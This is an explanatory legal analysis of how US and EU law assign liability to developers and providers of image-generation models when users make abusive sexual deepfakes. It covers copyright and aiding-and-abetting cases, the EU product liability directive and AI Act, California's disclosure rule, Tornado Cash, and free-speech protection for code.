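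In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the maker of the Betamax video recorder was not liable for customers who infringed copyright, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court found a distributor of file-sharing software liable. The software also had lawful uses, but the distributor had encouraged infringement, for example by marketing the software to users of the music-sharing program Napster.

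Lower courts had meanwhile accepted a third ground for liability, knowingly and materially contributing to infringement. Sony and other music companies relied on it against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. A jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict and removed the third ground. To be liable for contributing to infringement, a provider must now have intended it, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a tailored service is one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy* reports that the Court also noted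 that Cox had sent warnings and closed accounts.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She feared that internet providers would have little reason to act against infringers. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to protect AI companies whose users generate infringing material. The ruling does not cover copying that a company does itself.

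Vicarious liability is a separate doctrine that does not require knowledge of the infringement. It applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court found Cox not vicariously liable because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A developer who gives away weights neither profits directly from infringement nor can supervise users. A hosted service that charges for each picture might do both, so keeping control of a model increases the legal risk under this doctrine.

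The deepfake victim would need to rely on the general law of aiding and abetting, because harassment isn't copyright infringement. The leading modern case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub, his family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism statute, because the companies knew the group used their sites. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. Offering the group the same service as everyone else didn't meet that standard. In 2025 the Court rejected on similar grounds Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided dealers who supplied its cartels.

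*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a lower-court decision on which *Taamneh* drew heavily, shows the kind of help that does make someone liable. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar and for years kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a man during a burglary, and the court held her liable for the death even though she had not known of any plan to kill.

Publishing a general model is far closer to running Twitter than to keeping a burglar's books. The deepfake developer who read crash reports from people making pornography was more exposed to liability, though his repairs, like Twitter's service, went to everyone. Lepora and Goodin would call a developer complicit for knowingly contributing to abuse, but liability under US law usually requires more than that.

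### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer was not at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. The delay affects victims because a directive binds states, and people generally can't sue a company under it alone.

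The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet. It excludes "the mere source code", which it treats as information, like an e-book. It does not mention model weights, but a court would probably treat a model that people can run as software, since it causes harm when it runs.

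The directive excludes free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting a program on an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, but charging for it does, as does taking users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's program into its own product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that program.

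The preamble describes open source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and share the software. OpenRAIL licences restrict how a model may be used, so a hobbyist who chooses one to help prevent harm may lose the open source exclusion. But they should still escape liability if they supply the model outside any commercial activity, because under the directive this does not count as putting a product on the market.

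In misuse cases, the main obstacle to liability is proving a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by children or distracted workers. However, the preamble describes it as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and sexual harassment is predictable but not lawful. A manufacturer has a much weaker defence if a criminal exploits a flaw in the product. If a hacker uses a security hole to take control of a home robot and injure someone, the hacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

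The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. Where the directive applies, a manufacturer cannot use a licence to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the disclaimer in most software licences won't protect it from that person's claim.

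In 2022 the European Commission proposed a fault-based companion law that would have made it easier to sue over AI in other cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

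### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates developers but gives victims no right to compensation. Its rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of these models and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Meta has not signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but still has to obey the Act.

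A provider has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers who release a model under a free and open source licence, with public weights and information on its design and use, are exempt from the first two duties. They lose this exemption if they charge for the model or if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, including those from misuse, whatever licence they choose.

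Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²³ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it for a weekend on one chip, at 100 trillion operations a second, uses

10¹⁴ × 172,800 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. This is sensible for people who adapt a model to Estonian or tax law. But stripping out a model's safeguards can be just as cheap, and the person who does it does not become a provider either. The product liability directive has a better test for this case, because it asks whether the change altered the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and made the product more dangerous. Someone who meets that test and supplies the altered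 product commercially is liable as its manufacturer.

The Act's newest rule covers deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's exemption for open source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a free licence should be no defence. The ban's effect on someone who publishes only weights is less clear, because the Act distinguishes a model from a finished system.

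### California's disclosure rule

California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. It requires them to revoke the licences of recipients who disable the hidden disclosure. An amendment moved the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. Developers who break it face a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation.

The duty to revoke makes developers responsible only for how they respond to misuse they know about. A developer who never looks for altered copies will seldom have anything to revoke. One who does look may find an altered copy posted under a false name on a file-sharing site, with no licensee to notify. The duty is much easier to meet when the developer has supplied the model to a few companies under signed contracts.

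### Who has been pursued so far

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used a California statute against unlawful business practices to sue the operators of sixteen websites that "undressed" people in photographs. Henderson and Lemley note that the complaint describes how people had modified open source models to make the pictures. The city did not sue the models' developers. That choice fits the case law, because the operators advertised the abuse as their service, much as Grokster advertised to Napster's users.

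In January 2026 users of the social network X were getting Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to produce sexualised versions of other people's photographs. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. California's attorney general investigated xAI, and a woman whose pictures users had altered sued the company in New York, arguing that Grok was unsafe by design. Unlike a developer who publishes a model's weights, xAI ran the model on its own computers and could have blocked each request.

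Prosecutors have gone further against a developer outside machine learning. Roman Storm was one of three founders of Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, and in late August the judge had not decided a motion for acquittal.

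*Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026) reports that the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others later misuse. That seems exaggerated. According to prosecutors in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the founders did much more than write code: they paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profit. Storm also kept the service running after the FBI had publicly linked stolen money passing through it to North Korean hackers.

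In a separate Tornado Cash case, a federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the mixer's unchangeable programs, because code that nobody can alter is not "property" under the law. Those programs are the part of Tornado Cash that most resembles published weights. Storm's lawyers now cite *Cox*, which may help persuade a judge that knowing about customers' crimes isn't the same as intending them. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, and money laundering falls under a different statute.

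### One model, two authors

Suppose a hobbyist and a company in Belgium each publish the same image model on 10 December 2026, for users in Europe and the United States. The hobbyist posts the weights under a permissive licence and earns nothing from them. The company posts them to attract customers to its paid website, which runs the same model. Neither adds a nudity filter. A stranger uses the model to make sexual pictures of a former colleague and sends them to people in her office. A doctor diagnoses her with depression, and she loses three months' pay.

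| Route | The hobbyist | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | The abuse was foreseeable and a filter was cheap, but a court may well find no duty | The same for a download; a duty is more likely if he used the website |
| Aiding and abetting (US) | Not liable without encouragement or deliberate help | Not liable, unless it advertised the abuse or deliberately helped him |
| EU product liability | Outside the directive | Covered, if she can prove a defect |
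| AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably outside, since the supply is not commercial | Covered if the model is large enough |
| AI Act, ban on sexual deepfake systems | Probably outside for the same reason | The website is at serious risk |
| California's disclosure rule | Outside | Covered only above a million monthly users |

Her best claim against the company is probably under the product liability directive, once Belgium has passed the law implementing it. Her diagnosed depression counts as damage, as do the resulting lost pay and treatment costs. If she had been humiliated but not ill, she would have no claim under the directive.

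She still has to show that a model which worked perfectly was defective. The new ban on sexual deepfake systems may help her, because the directive tells courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. She could argue that the ban is such a requirement. The company would reply that the ban protects dignity and privacy more than health, and no court has yet decided the question.

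Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the hobbyist starts selling custom versions of the model, the supply becomes commercial and the exclusion no longer applies. If the woman complains to the company, it can close the stranger's account, which the hobbyist could not do. If the company leaves the account open, her negligence claim gets stronger, because the company now knows both the abuser and the victim.

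The hobbyist's better position is hard to justify by the harm, which is the same in both cases. One reason to treat the company more strictly is that it earns money from the model and can buy insurance or raise its prices. But some of the company's extra exposure comes from the website, where it could have added a check that no downloader could remove. A law that penalises control too heavily gives companies a reason to publish weights and give up control. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by applying its systemic risk duties to the largest models whether or not their weights are public.

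### Whether publishing code is protected speech

In the United States, a developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of code. Courts have partly agreed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York held that code is speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

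The argument is weaker for weights, because nobody reads them the way programmers read source code. The developer's best reply is that researchers do study weights, and a ban on publishing them would stop this research along with the abuse. That is a good objection to a ban, but a less convincing one to a rule that makes developers pay for harm they carelessly enabled.

The First Amendment does not always protect instructions for committing crimes. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, following a manual called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few developers of general models would concede such an intent, but a court might infer it from an undressing app's advertisements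 if they made the app's purpose obvious.

A liability rule based on intent therefore raises few free-speech problems, and *Taamneh* and *Cox* already come close to requiring intent. A negligence rule raises more, because a developer who can't predict what a jury will call careless may withhold a useful model, just as a publisher might withhold a chemistry textbook. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by naming the precautions they expect, such as a nudity filter in a finished face-swapping program.

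### The worry about volunteers

Volunteers object to liability on practical grounds. Being sued is expensive even for a defendant who wins, and someone who maintains a free program in the evenings has no legal department and probably no insurance. If the law treated volunteers like companies, many would stop, including people whose software hardly anyone misuses.

The EU's exclusion addresses much of this. Under it, when a company makes money from a volunteer's work, as is common, the liability falls on the company. Small software firms fall outside the exclusion but can ask a larger customer to waive its right to recover compensation from them. But these protections apply only to product liability, and the directive does not change national negligence law.

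Victims can fairly object that the exclusion applies regardless of what the software does. Volunteers built much of the world's face-swapping software, and its victims cannot recover damages from them under the directive, just as they could not from volunteers who wrote a calendar program. A narrower exclusion could still cover volunteers' software generally, but not finished programs that have one well-known form of abuse and no reasonable safeguard against it. Few volunteers would have to change anything, and those who did could usually comply with a few days' work.

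The directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes for people who can't hold anyone liable, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme could help someone injured by a defect in a volunteer's program, but it would help the woman in the deepfake only if a court first accepted that a program could be defective for doing what its user asked.
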